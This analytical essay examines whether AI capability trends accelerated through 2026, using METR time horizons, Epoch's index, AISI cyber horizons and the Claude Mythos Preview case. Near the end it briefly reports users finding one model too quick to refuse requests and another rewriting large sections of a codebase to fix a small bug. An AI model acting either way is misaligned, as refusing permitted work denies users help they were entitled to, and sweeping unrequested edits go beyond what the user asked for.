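The recent trend is steeper on the new tasks because they lowered the scores of old models and raised those of newer ones. The horizon of the first GPT-4, released in 2023, fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. (These are January's figures, from before METR fixed its curve-fitting mistake.) Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. About four-fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4's lower score, and the rest from Opus 4.5's higher one.

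METR also moved its tests to different software, but that made little difference. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes in the old software and 119 in the new. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the new suite better overall. But people had completed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

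Whether a new model looks like a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was 1.3 doublings longer. That put it about six weeks ahead of the 89-day trend, a small deviation from the recent pace, but six months ahead of the 196-day trend, a substantial jump from the historical pace. The measurement is also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the estimate of 12 hours.

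### The November 2026 update

METR's next version used the longer tasks described earlier, and models did less well on its open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the time horizon of frontier models now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Newsroom America gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months is close to the later figure for models from 2023 onwards.

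This time both the tasks and the newest models had changed, which makes it harder to separate their effects. A calculation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, offers a rough comparison. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* includes a doubling time based on METR's earlier tasks: 4.2 months since the first reasoning models in late 2024, or 4.0 months if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is included. (AISI used METR's 80% horizons, which need not grow at quite the same rate as the 50% ones.)

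The November doubling time of 3.6 months is 10% to 14% shorter than the earlier estimates of about four months. In January, changing the tasks had by itself shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth. The new tasks could therefore explain the whole drop, so the November figure is weak evidence that agents' progress sped up during 2026.

GPT-6 Astra also seems to have roughly the time horizon that the existing trend predicted, although it came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which the company's president called a generational leap. Time horizons rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to a 40-hour week for GPT-6 Astra in September. That is 1.7 doublings in about seven months, or one every four months. The two scores come from different sets of tasks, and the first is very uncertain, so the comparison could miss a jump equal to several months of progress.

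METR's data show smooth growth since 2019, at a rate that has increased. The doubling time depends on the tasks and the starting date, but the increase appears in both versions of the task suite for which METR published the comparison. It is less clear whether the rate rose suddenly or gradually, and whether there was also a one-time jump in ability.

### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

A flexible enough curve can fit almost any past data, so a good fit is poor evidence that a curve describes how progress works. A stricter test is to hide the later data and see which curve predicts them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April for four measures:

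- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale;
- an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch built from results on several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | How progress behaves |
|---|---|
| Global linear | Constant pace throughout |
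| Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with different levels and slopes |
| Piecewise linear | Constant pace that may change at one date |
| Log-augmented linear | Very gentle acceleration |
| Quadratic | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Acceleration of adjustable strength |
| Exponential | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
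| Hyperbolic | Progress heads towards infinity at a finite date |

Because METR's horizons are on a logarithmic scale here, an upward-bending curve means that the doubling time itself gets shorter.

For the time horizon, Epoch fitted all eight curves to the results of models released up to January 2024 and used each curve to predict the results of later models. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, which is long enough to count as forecasting but short enough for the few years of data available.

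If developers start to publish every small improvement, recent models will make up more of the data, which could bias such a test. Epoch therefore ran it on four versions of the data: only record-setting models; only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best score available on each day; and a daily score that rose gradually from one record to the next. Its main conclusions held in all four. Epoch also checked whether leaving out a single model, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first.

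The reasoning split performed best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models brought a one-off rise in performance (a level shift) and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models (a change of slope).

The evidence for the change of slope is stronger than the evidence for the level shift. On each individual measure, several of the other upward-bending curves also predicted well, and Epoch says it cannot determine a precise growth rate. A quadratic curve has no step, so if it predicts nearly as well as two separate lines, gradual acceleration remains a plausible explanation.

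The reasoning split also had an advantage over the alternatives, because Epoch chose the boundary between the two groups after reasoning models had appeared and proved important. An analyst in the summer of 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. The test shows that the split describes what happened well, but not that anyone could have predicted the break.

Hiding data also doesn't address Lewis's objection that newer benchmarks may stretch the scale. If they do, later models' scores will be stretched too, and a curve with a bend will predict them well even without a real change in the pace of progress.

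### What the acceleration may not cover

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in their recent reinforcement learning. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. The result is a reason for caution about how general the acceleration is, but it does not prove that some abilities did not accelerate.

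The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Epoch warns that abilities that are harder to check may have accelerated less.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of this complaint using figures from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the benchmark trends overstate the pace of progress as well as its level. However, the evidence that the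 gap is widening covers only four months at one company, and Naam compares OpenAI's figures with extrapolated horizons, not with ones that METR measured.

Epoch is also careful about attributing the change to "reasoning", because around the same few months developers began to use more computing power when running models, did more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and trained models to write out their reasoning. The data show a change at about that time but can't separate these causes.

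### How big was the step in 2024?

In September 2026, Epoch AI published updated trends for the ECI frontier. Reasoning models had advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The gap between the two lines is an estimate of the initial step. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line was at about 132.6. The difference of 4.7 points is roughly nine months of progress at the older pace.

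When o1-mini was released, nobody could have been confident that the trend had broken. It scored 136.6, within Epoch's 90% prediction interval for the next non-reasoning model, which ran up to about 137.7. The full o1 model, released in December, scored 142.7, well above the interval's upper end, which was about 139 by then. Only this second release stood out from the noise, even though the trend line was fitted later, with more data than any analyst had at the time.

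Nine months may also be too much. The non-reasoning line averages two very different years:

- From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the frontier rose from 126.2 to 126.5.
- From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 a year later, non-reasoning models gained 11.1 points.

The second of these gains is not far below the 14 points a year that Epoch found for reasoning models. The frontier had already climbed 3.5 points between February and June 2024, before any reasoning model existed. The formula for months ahead of trend gives o1-mini a jump of about four months if the February-to-June pace is used as the earlier trend, and nearly ten months if the line's average pace is used instead.

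Progress may therefore have started to accelerate in early 2024, before the first reasoning models. Individual scores from that period are too uncertain to settle this, with intervals commonly five to ten points wide. But Epoch's caution about several changes happening together is consistent with an earlier start, because better training can also help models that don't write out long reasoning.

GPT-4 looks more like a jump between generations. It scored 126.2, about 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no model in Epoch's data beat it for almost a year. Epoch's non-reasoning trend line begins with GPT-4, so it can't show how far GPT-4 was above any earlier trend. Starting the line at such a high score also lowers its slope, so the later acceleration looks larger.

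### Small steps since the first reasoning models

After September 2024, the ECI frontier followed a straight line closely. Epoch's data contain 13 record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. The table compares eight of them with the line and converts each difference into months at 14 points a year.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend on that date | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 | −0.6 |
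| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.4 |

The other five were also within two months of the trend line. GPT-5, which OpenAI gave a new whole version number, was almost exactly on the line, and GPT-5.5 Pro was further ahead of it than GPT-5.

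Epoch fitted the line to these same models, so a line drawn halfway through the period would have missed the later ones by more. For a new record-setting model in mid-2026, Epoch's 90% prediction interval runs from about three points below the trend to five above it, or roughly three months behind to four months ahead. Even so, there was no gap between these 13 models like the year-long wait after GPT-4, and a broad measure of ability rose in small steps at a steady pace for nearly two years.

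### Faster growth on cyber tasks

AISI measures time horizons for a narrower skill, finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Its tasks include attacking web applications and reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

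In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counted from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The later estimate includes new models and leaves out any slower years before the reasoning era, so the drop doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. Starting the fit in 2024 shortened METR's estimated doubling time on its original tasks from 196 days to 109, without any new results.

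The February figure doesn't depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's estimate is also close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software tasks, which is some evidence that the pace isn't specific to one set of tests. However, the two trends include many of the same models, and the skills tested overlap.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). This keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do, since they make better use of more tokens. Without the limit, the strongest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Nearly two-thirds of the task lengths are experts' estimates.

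The change of slope in the cyber data is fairly convincing. Then, in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed well above both of AISI's trends. AISI left open whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tests were too short to measure how far above the trend the two models were.

### Above the line in late 2026

The ECI may have stopped rising smoothly in the autumn. In Epoch's September data, no model released by mid-August had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5, so by the start of September the frontier was a little over two months behind the trend. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, above the "pre-Astra trend" for reasoning models.

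Epoch's September trend line predicts about 168 for early November. A score of 174 is six points, or five months of progress, above that and at the upper edge of the 90% prediction interval. None of the 13 earlier record-setters was nearly as far from the line. The phrase "pre-Astra" suggests that Epoch's staff already saw GPT-6 Astra as a possible break, even though it looked ordinary on METR's time horizon.

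Part of the gap could come from the index itself. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating scores and their uncertainty. Scores from the new method may not be on quite the same scale as the September trend, and a difference of two or three points would change the size of the jump considerably. However, there are other hints of a faster pace. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports METR's estimate of the acceleration on Anthropic's own capability index, though METR could not firmly attribute it to any one cause.

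The next few releases should show whether the frontier made a single jump or is now advancing faster. If it jumped once and growth continues at 14 points a year, the best model in May 2027 should score about 181. If the pace has doubled, it should score about 188.

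## Was Claude Mythos Preview a break from the trend?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software that the company gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, described "a striking leap" in many benchmark scores since Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Analysts have since estimated that Mythos Preview was between less than one month and about seven months ahead of trend. Their estimates differ mostly because they used different tests and compared the model with different predecessors.

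### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic measured general ability with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's internal ones. Few benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

To detect acceleration, Anthropic keeps only the models that raised its own record. It picks one as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that the pace doubled. Anthropic ran the test with each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. A newsletter post, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, gives the slopes for two of these breakpoints.

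| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio depends heavily on the breakpoint because so few models come after it. When Opus 4.6 is the breakpoint, the later slope reflects little besides Mythos Preview itself, and a single leap over two months looks like a very steep line. Suppose that progress is otherwise steady and that the later line runs straight from the breakpoint to the new model. Then:

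slope ratio = 1 + months ahead of trend ÷ months since the breakpoint

A model five months ahead of trend gives a ratio of 3.5 if the breakpoint was two months earlier, 2.1 if it was four and a half months earlier, and 1.4 if it was a year earlier. A one-off jump of five months would therefore produce roughly Anthropic's range. The test cannot show that the pace changed permanently, and Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the new slope would continue.

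To check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears, Anthropic also recalculated the index at each past release date, using only the data available then. The upward bend remained when the company varied its data and methods, but its size changed considerably. Anthropic is most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's score. The score also has wide error bars because few of the benchmarks are hard enough to test a model this strong.

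### Five months above Anthropic's own line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later, and its system card for that model contains a more useful comparison. The company fitted a straight line to eight record-setting models up to and including Opus 4.6. This line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, so in months:

- Mythos Preview: 5.8 ÷ 13.6 × 12 = 5.1 months ahead
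- Opus 4.7: 1.0 ÷ 13.6 × 12 = 0.9 months ahead

The second figure is within the normal scatter around the line. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, reported that Anthropic publicly ranked Opus 4.7 below Mythos, which it was withholding. Customers limited to Anthropic's generally available models therefore saw no break from the trend that April.

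Mythos Preview's lead could still be real even though Opus 4.7's score was ordinary, because the two are different models. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the gap to Mythos Preview's larger size. Opus 4.7's score also doesn't show whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research, because Opus 4.7 came out only nine days later, too soon to reflect any such effect.

The gap between the two models also changed little when Anthropic used a different set of benchmarks. In May, it recalculated their scores with 11 benchmarks instead of 25 and got 158.3 for Mythos Preview and 154.1 for Opus 4.7, a difference of 4.2 points. The earlier figures imply a difference of about 4.5, after accounting for the trend line's rise over nine days. The similar result makes the gap more credible, although the two sets of benchmarks probably overlap.

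*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses the same index, but its title makes the leap sound larger. The paper multiplies the highest slope ratio, 4.28, by the two months since Opus 4.6 to get 8.6 months of progress. The old trend would have produced two of those months of progress, so the model would be 6.6 months ahead of it.

Even that may be an overestimate. A slope of 67.4 points a year implies a gain of about 11 points in two months, but the author read a gain of about eight from Anthropic's chart, from roughly 153 to 161. Eight points is about six months of progress at the old pace, so gaining them in two months puts Mythos Preview about four months ahead. The author acknowledges the mismatch, suspects an error in reading the chart, and thinks the jump is probably an outlier.

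*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistician's post, notes that Anthropic scaled its first chart using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and corrected the mistake in the Opus 4.7 system card. The correction may be why the old trend fell from about 15.7 points a year to 13.6. If it only rescaled the index, it changed every gap by the same proportion and didn't affect the slope ratios or the number of months ahead.

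Both posts converted the score into a time horizon. The statistician predicted a 50% horizon of 40 hours for Mythos Preview, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* arrived at 87 hours. Both started from Anthropic's index, so neither figure is independent evidence of a jump. METR could not have checked them because its tasks at the time were too short.

### A jump for Anthropic or for the whole field?

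Anthropic's line includes only Anthropic's models. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis in the newsletter Point Estimate, compared Mythos Preview with models from every developer. It used Epoch's published code and the public benchmark scores to estimate that Mythos Preview would score 160.35 on Epoch's index, about one month ahead of the trend across all developers, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one questionable benchmark and adding several others raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead.

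The questionable benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems on which Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Taken alone, this score was ten months ahead of trend. However, OpenAI had found that at least 16% of the problems were faulty, often because the tests reject correct solutions. Mythos Preview had to pass more than half of the faulty problems to score 93.9%, which suggests that it may have seen some of the expected answers in training. Anthropic denies that memorization is the main reason for the gain. Scores had also barely moved for nearly a year, and when the trend is that flat, even a small gain equals many months of progress.

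Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion about the whole field by converting Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam found that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. On this view, Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's and had now moved narrowly ahead. Public scores support the idea that Anthropic had been behind. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists 156 for Anthropic's best model of February 2026 and 160 for OpenAI's best model of March.

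The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that Naam's analysis is meaningful. The conversion is fragile because so few tests link the two scales. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also notes that Naam's score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, did not match Epoch's. But the first two estimates in *How good is Mythos?* come directly from public benchmark results, without the conversion, so the case that Anthropic was mostly catching up does not depend on Naam's chart.

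Mowshowitz accepts the comparison with other developers but argues that Claude should also be judged against earlier Claude models. Those models scored lower on Epoch's index than their other qualities suggested, and Mythos Preview presumably shares their weaknesses. If it no longer scores low, something changed that people should expect to see again in Anthropic's next models. This is a good argument for anyone trying to predict what Anthropic will release, but the trend across all developers is the right comparison for judging whether the best AI in the world suddenly became much better.

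Catching up with the industry explains only part of the difference between five months and one or two. *How good is Mythos?* gives Opus 4.6 a public score of 155.2, so Mythos Preview gained between five and six points in two months. At the industry's pace of 14 points a year, this is a jump of about 2.4 to 3.4 months. Even compared with an earlier Claude model, then, Mythos Preview made a smaller jump on public tests than on Anthropic's mostly internal ones. About a month and a half of the public-test jump brought Anthropic level with the industry's trend, and the rest put it ahead. These figures are rough because the uncertainty in each estimate is larger than the differences between the estimates.

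The size of Mythos Preview's lead also depends on the date used. *How good is Mythos?* dates every other model by its general release, but Mythos Preview by its announcement, because the public could not use it. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Claude Fable 5, the first generally available model with at least the same overall ability, came out on 9 June. If Mythos Preview had gone on general release then, its lead over Anthropic's old trend line would have been three months instead of five.

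### Cyber skills: three weeks ahead or seven months?

The estimates differ most for cybersecurity, the skill that made Mythos Preview famous. In May, *How good is Mythos?* fitted a trend to each of several cyber benchmarks and found a median lead over the trend of 0.75 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber index and found Mythos Preview seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

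Part of the explanation is that the two analyses did not always measure the same model. Testers first received an early checkpoint with cyber ability close to GPT-5.5's. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. For example, it completed a simulated network attack that the early checkpoint had never finished. The April version's results arrived too late for the May analysis.

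The choice of tests also made a large difference. *How good is Mythos?* treats CyberGym, in which an agent has to reproduce known software weaknesses, as the strongest evidence against a big jump. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% there, almost exactly on trend and barely above GPT-5.5's 81.8%. Epoch suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so that a much stronger model could hardly have scored higher. Anthropic's own results, published with Opus 4.8, show how much depends on the test:

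| Test, without safeguards | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: weaknesses reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: average score out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
| Firefox: attempts that produced a full working exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

Mythos Preview looks like the next small step after Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, but it does far better than Opus 4.8 on the Firefox test, where the agent has to turn a crash in the browser's code into a working attack.

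Taking the median hides differences like these. If a model is on trend on five tests and a year ahead on three, its median result is on trend. Epoch's index combines the results of all its tests, including the large gains, and Epoch reports that much of Mythos Preview's lead came from big improvements on four of them. Some of these four were new tests on which scores still had room to rise. Epoch's estimate is therefore the better guide to the version that Anthropic's partners received, but it mostly concerns writing exploits. Epoch found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in discovering weaknesses.

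| Analysis | What it measured | Compared with | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 system card | General ability, mostly internal tests | Earlier Anthropic models | 5.1 |
| *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* | General ability, mostly internal tests | Earlier Anthropic models | 6.6 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General ability, public tests | Models from all developers | 1 to 2 |
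| *How good is Mythos?* | Median of several cyber tests | Models from all developers | 0.75 |
| Epoch AI | Index of about fifteen cyber tests | Models from all developers | 7 |

AISI left open whether the high scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on its own cyber tests were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks in AISI's suite, even under a tight token budget, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. Two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, which makes a fluke at one of them less likely, but two models released so close together are not enough to establish a faster trend.

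### Opus 4.6, a less certain case

Opus 4.6 had also looked like a jump in February, on METR's time horizon. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and two and a half months later Opus 4.6 reached about 12. In January, METR had estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 130 days for models since 2023. At that rate, it would have grown from five hours to only about 7.5 in two and a half months. Reaching 12 hours would have taken almost three months more, so Opus 4.6 was that far ahead of trend.

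The 95% interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the predicted 7.5. Converted to months in the same way, the interval runs from two months behind trend to 13 months ahead. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty about the jump, because METR tested the earlier models on the same tasks. But when METR left out the public tasks, its estimate fell to 7.2 hours, which would put Opus 4.6 roughly on trend.

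Opus 4.6 was clearly a strong model. Cotra notes that, of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. It remains uncertain whether it was stronger than expected for a model released in February. It did not stand out on Anthropic's index, and the company included it in the steady trend that Mythos Preview later broke.

### Why the new model must stay out of the trend

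Including a new model when fitting a trend line pulls the line towards that model and makes its lead look smaller. The calculation for Opus 4.6 avoids this by using a doubling time that METR published before the model existed. Anthropic's line of 13.6 points a year ends with Opus 4.6, and *How good is Mythos?* leaves Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 out of its trends.

The earlier example of a level shift shows how large the effect can be. The best scores were 40, 43, 46 and 49 at three-month intervals and then 58 at month 12, six months ahead of trend. A least-squares line fitted to all five points has a slope of 1.4 points a month and reaches 55.6 at month 12. The model is only 2.4 points above this line, which at the steeper slope puts it 1.7 months ahead of trend instead of six.

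Later models cause the same problem if they are also ahead of the old trend. An analyst who fits a line in December to every model of 2026 may find nothing unusual in April, because the line already reflects the faster progress. That line can describe the year well, but it does not show what people had reason to expect before Mythos Preview.

### Did the lead last?

Anthropic's next releases showed no further jump. Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7 and scored 1.4 points higher on the smaller set of tests, close to the 1.6 points that the old trend predicts for six weeks. It was still 2.8 points below Mythos Preview.

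Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview on 9 June, two months after the original. It sells the model as Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners and, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair calls Mythos 5 the company's most capable model so far but places its ability in AI research "on the expected trendline of improvement". Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. If it scored at least as high as Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index, it was still at least three months ahead of the trend line that ended with Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's models had kept much of their lead over the old trend.

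Across all developers, Mythos Preview's lead was small and did not last. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch's public index in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, slightly above both estimates for Mythos Preview in *How good is Mythos?*. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, within half a month of the industry's trend. The gain since April was only one or two points, less than the two-plus points expected at the old pace, so there was no sign yet of a faster trend.

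Anthropic's frontier did not advance over the summer either. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The frontier moved again in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the new model advanced coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on Epoch's index, about five months ahead of the industry's trend. The industry's frontier had been on or slightly below trend during the summer, so this looks like a new rise rather than a continuation of April's lead.

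Anthropic's models, taken alone, show some evidence of more than one leap. Under the slope-ratio formula, a single lead of five months produces a ratio of about 1.6 at eight months after the breakpoint and 1.4 after a year, as ordinary releases dilute it. METR later estimated that progress on Anthropic's index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. If that estimate is accurate, it would require either a second leap or a lasting increase in pace, but the error bars on Anthropic's scores are wide enough that a single leap could still explain it.

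## Do different agent abilities improve at the same pace?

Claude Mythos Preview's lead came mostly from one skill, writing exploits, and later models have been just as uneven. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is close to the trend line for reasoning models, which predicts about 165 for early September 2026, when OpenAI released the model. But GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics-only version of the index and scored 164 on the software engineering version, three points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

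The weakness in software engineering remained after a point update. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. It had the best overall result but did badly at software engineering.

### One summer at two companies

OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Astra alongside those for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two successive Anthropic models, Fable 5 (June) and Fable 5.1 (September). The results show how much each company's scores changed from one model to the next on the same tests.

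| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% to 64.6% | 21.4% to 52.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 18.1% to 41.4% | 17.4% to 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long command-line jobs) | 37.3% to 57.9% | 44.5% to 55.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main (coding) | 47.5% to 53.3% | 53.5% to 50.9% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 72.7% to 74.1% | 69.9% to 67.4% |

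The two companies made their largest gains on the same test, and the ranking of the others is almost the same too. Scientific computing improved enormously at both, while the two coding tests hardly moved. This makes it unlikely that the unevenness is an accident of one company's training run. Low starting scores left more room for improvement, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the models were failing about half of FrontierCode and made little progress there. (OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra an extra instruction about clean code on FrontierCode, so its small gain may be partly due to that.)

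When scores change on some tests but not others, an average depends heavily on which tests it includes. GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's index, more than three months of progress at the industry's usual pace. On another broad average, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it gained 0.3 points, from 60.9 to 61.2.

Some abilities may get worse. Fable 5.1's lower coding scores could be noise, but users have complained of similar setbacks in other models. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) recounts that users found Claude Opus 4.7 worse than its predecessor and too quick to refuse requests. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, users complained that it rewrote large sections of a codebase to fix a small bug.

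### Using a computer

Computer use has advanced in fairly small steps. On OSWorld 2.0, the benchmark of long office jobs, the best agent earned 54.8% of the partial credit in June 2026. On a subset of tasks that need no internet access, Claude Opus 5 reached 70.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra reached 72.6% in September. The June score covers the full set of tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the later two.

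OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra mainly with its own earlier model, which makes the steps look larger. The second column below gives the best score among the other models in OpenAI's comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Anthropic model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | 65.7% | 70.2% (Opus 5) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% (Opus 5) | 59.3% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 76.9% | 87.3% (Fable 5) | 92.7% |
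| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4% | 90.8% (Opus 5) | 91.5% |

Between a third and two-thirds of each of OpenAI's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the previous best score from any lab. The rest brought OpenAI level with Anthropic. The best scores rose by 0.7 to 5.4 points. These are small increases, although BrowseComp scores are too close to the maximum to show a large one.

Scores rose similarly in tests of agents that operate a company's software. The data company Toloka runs a benchmark of such work. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 models, from April, reliably solved 46% to 48% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.1% in May, and Fable 5 solved 57.8% in June.

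### Exploring an unfamiliar setting

The most dramatic rise in scores in 2026 was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions. An agent has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. Its score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1%.

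| Model | Date | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | March 2026 | under 1% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By September 2026 | 7.8% | Not adapted |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Not adapted |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% | Adapted |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | Standard |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% | Adapted |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | Standard |

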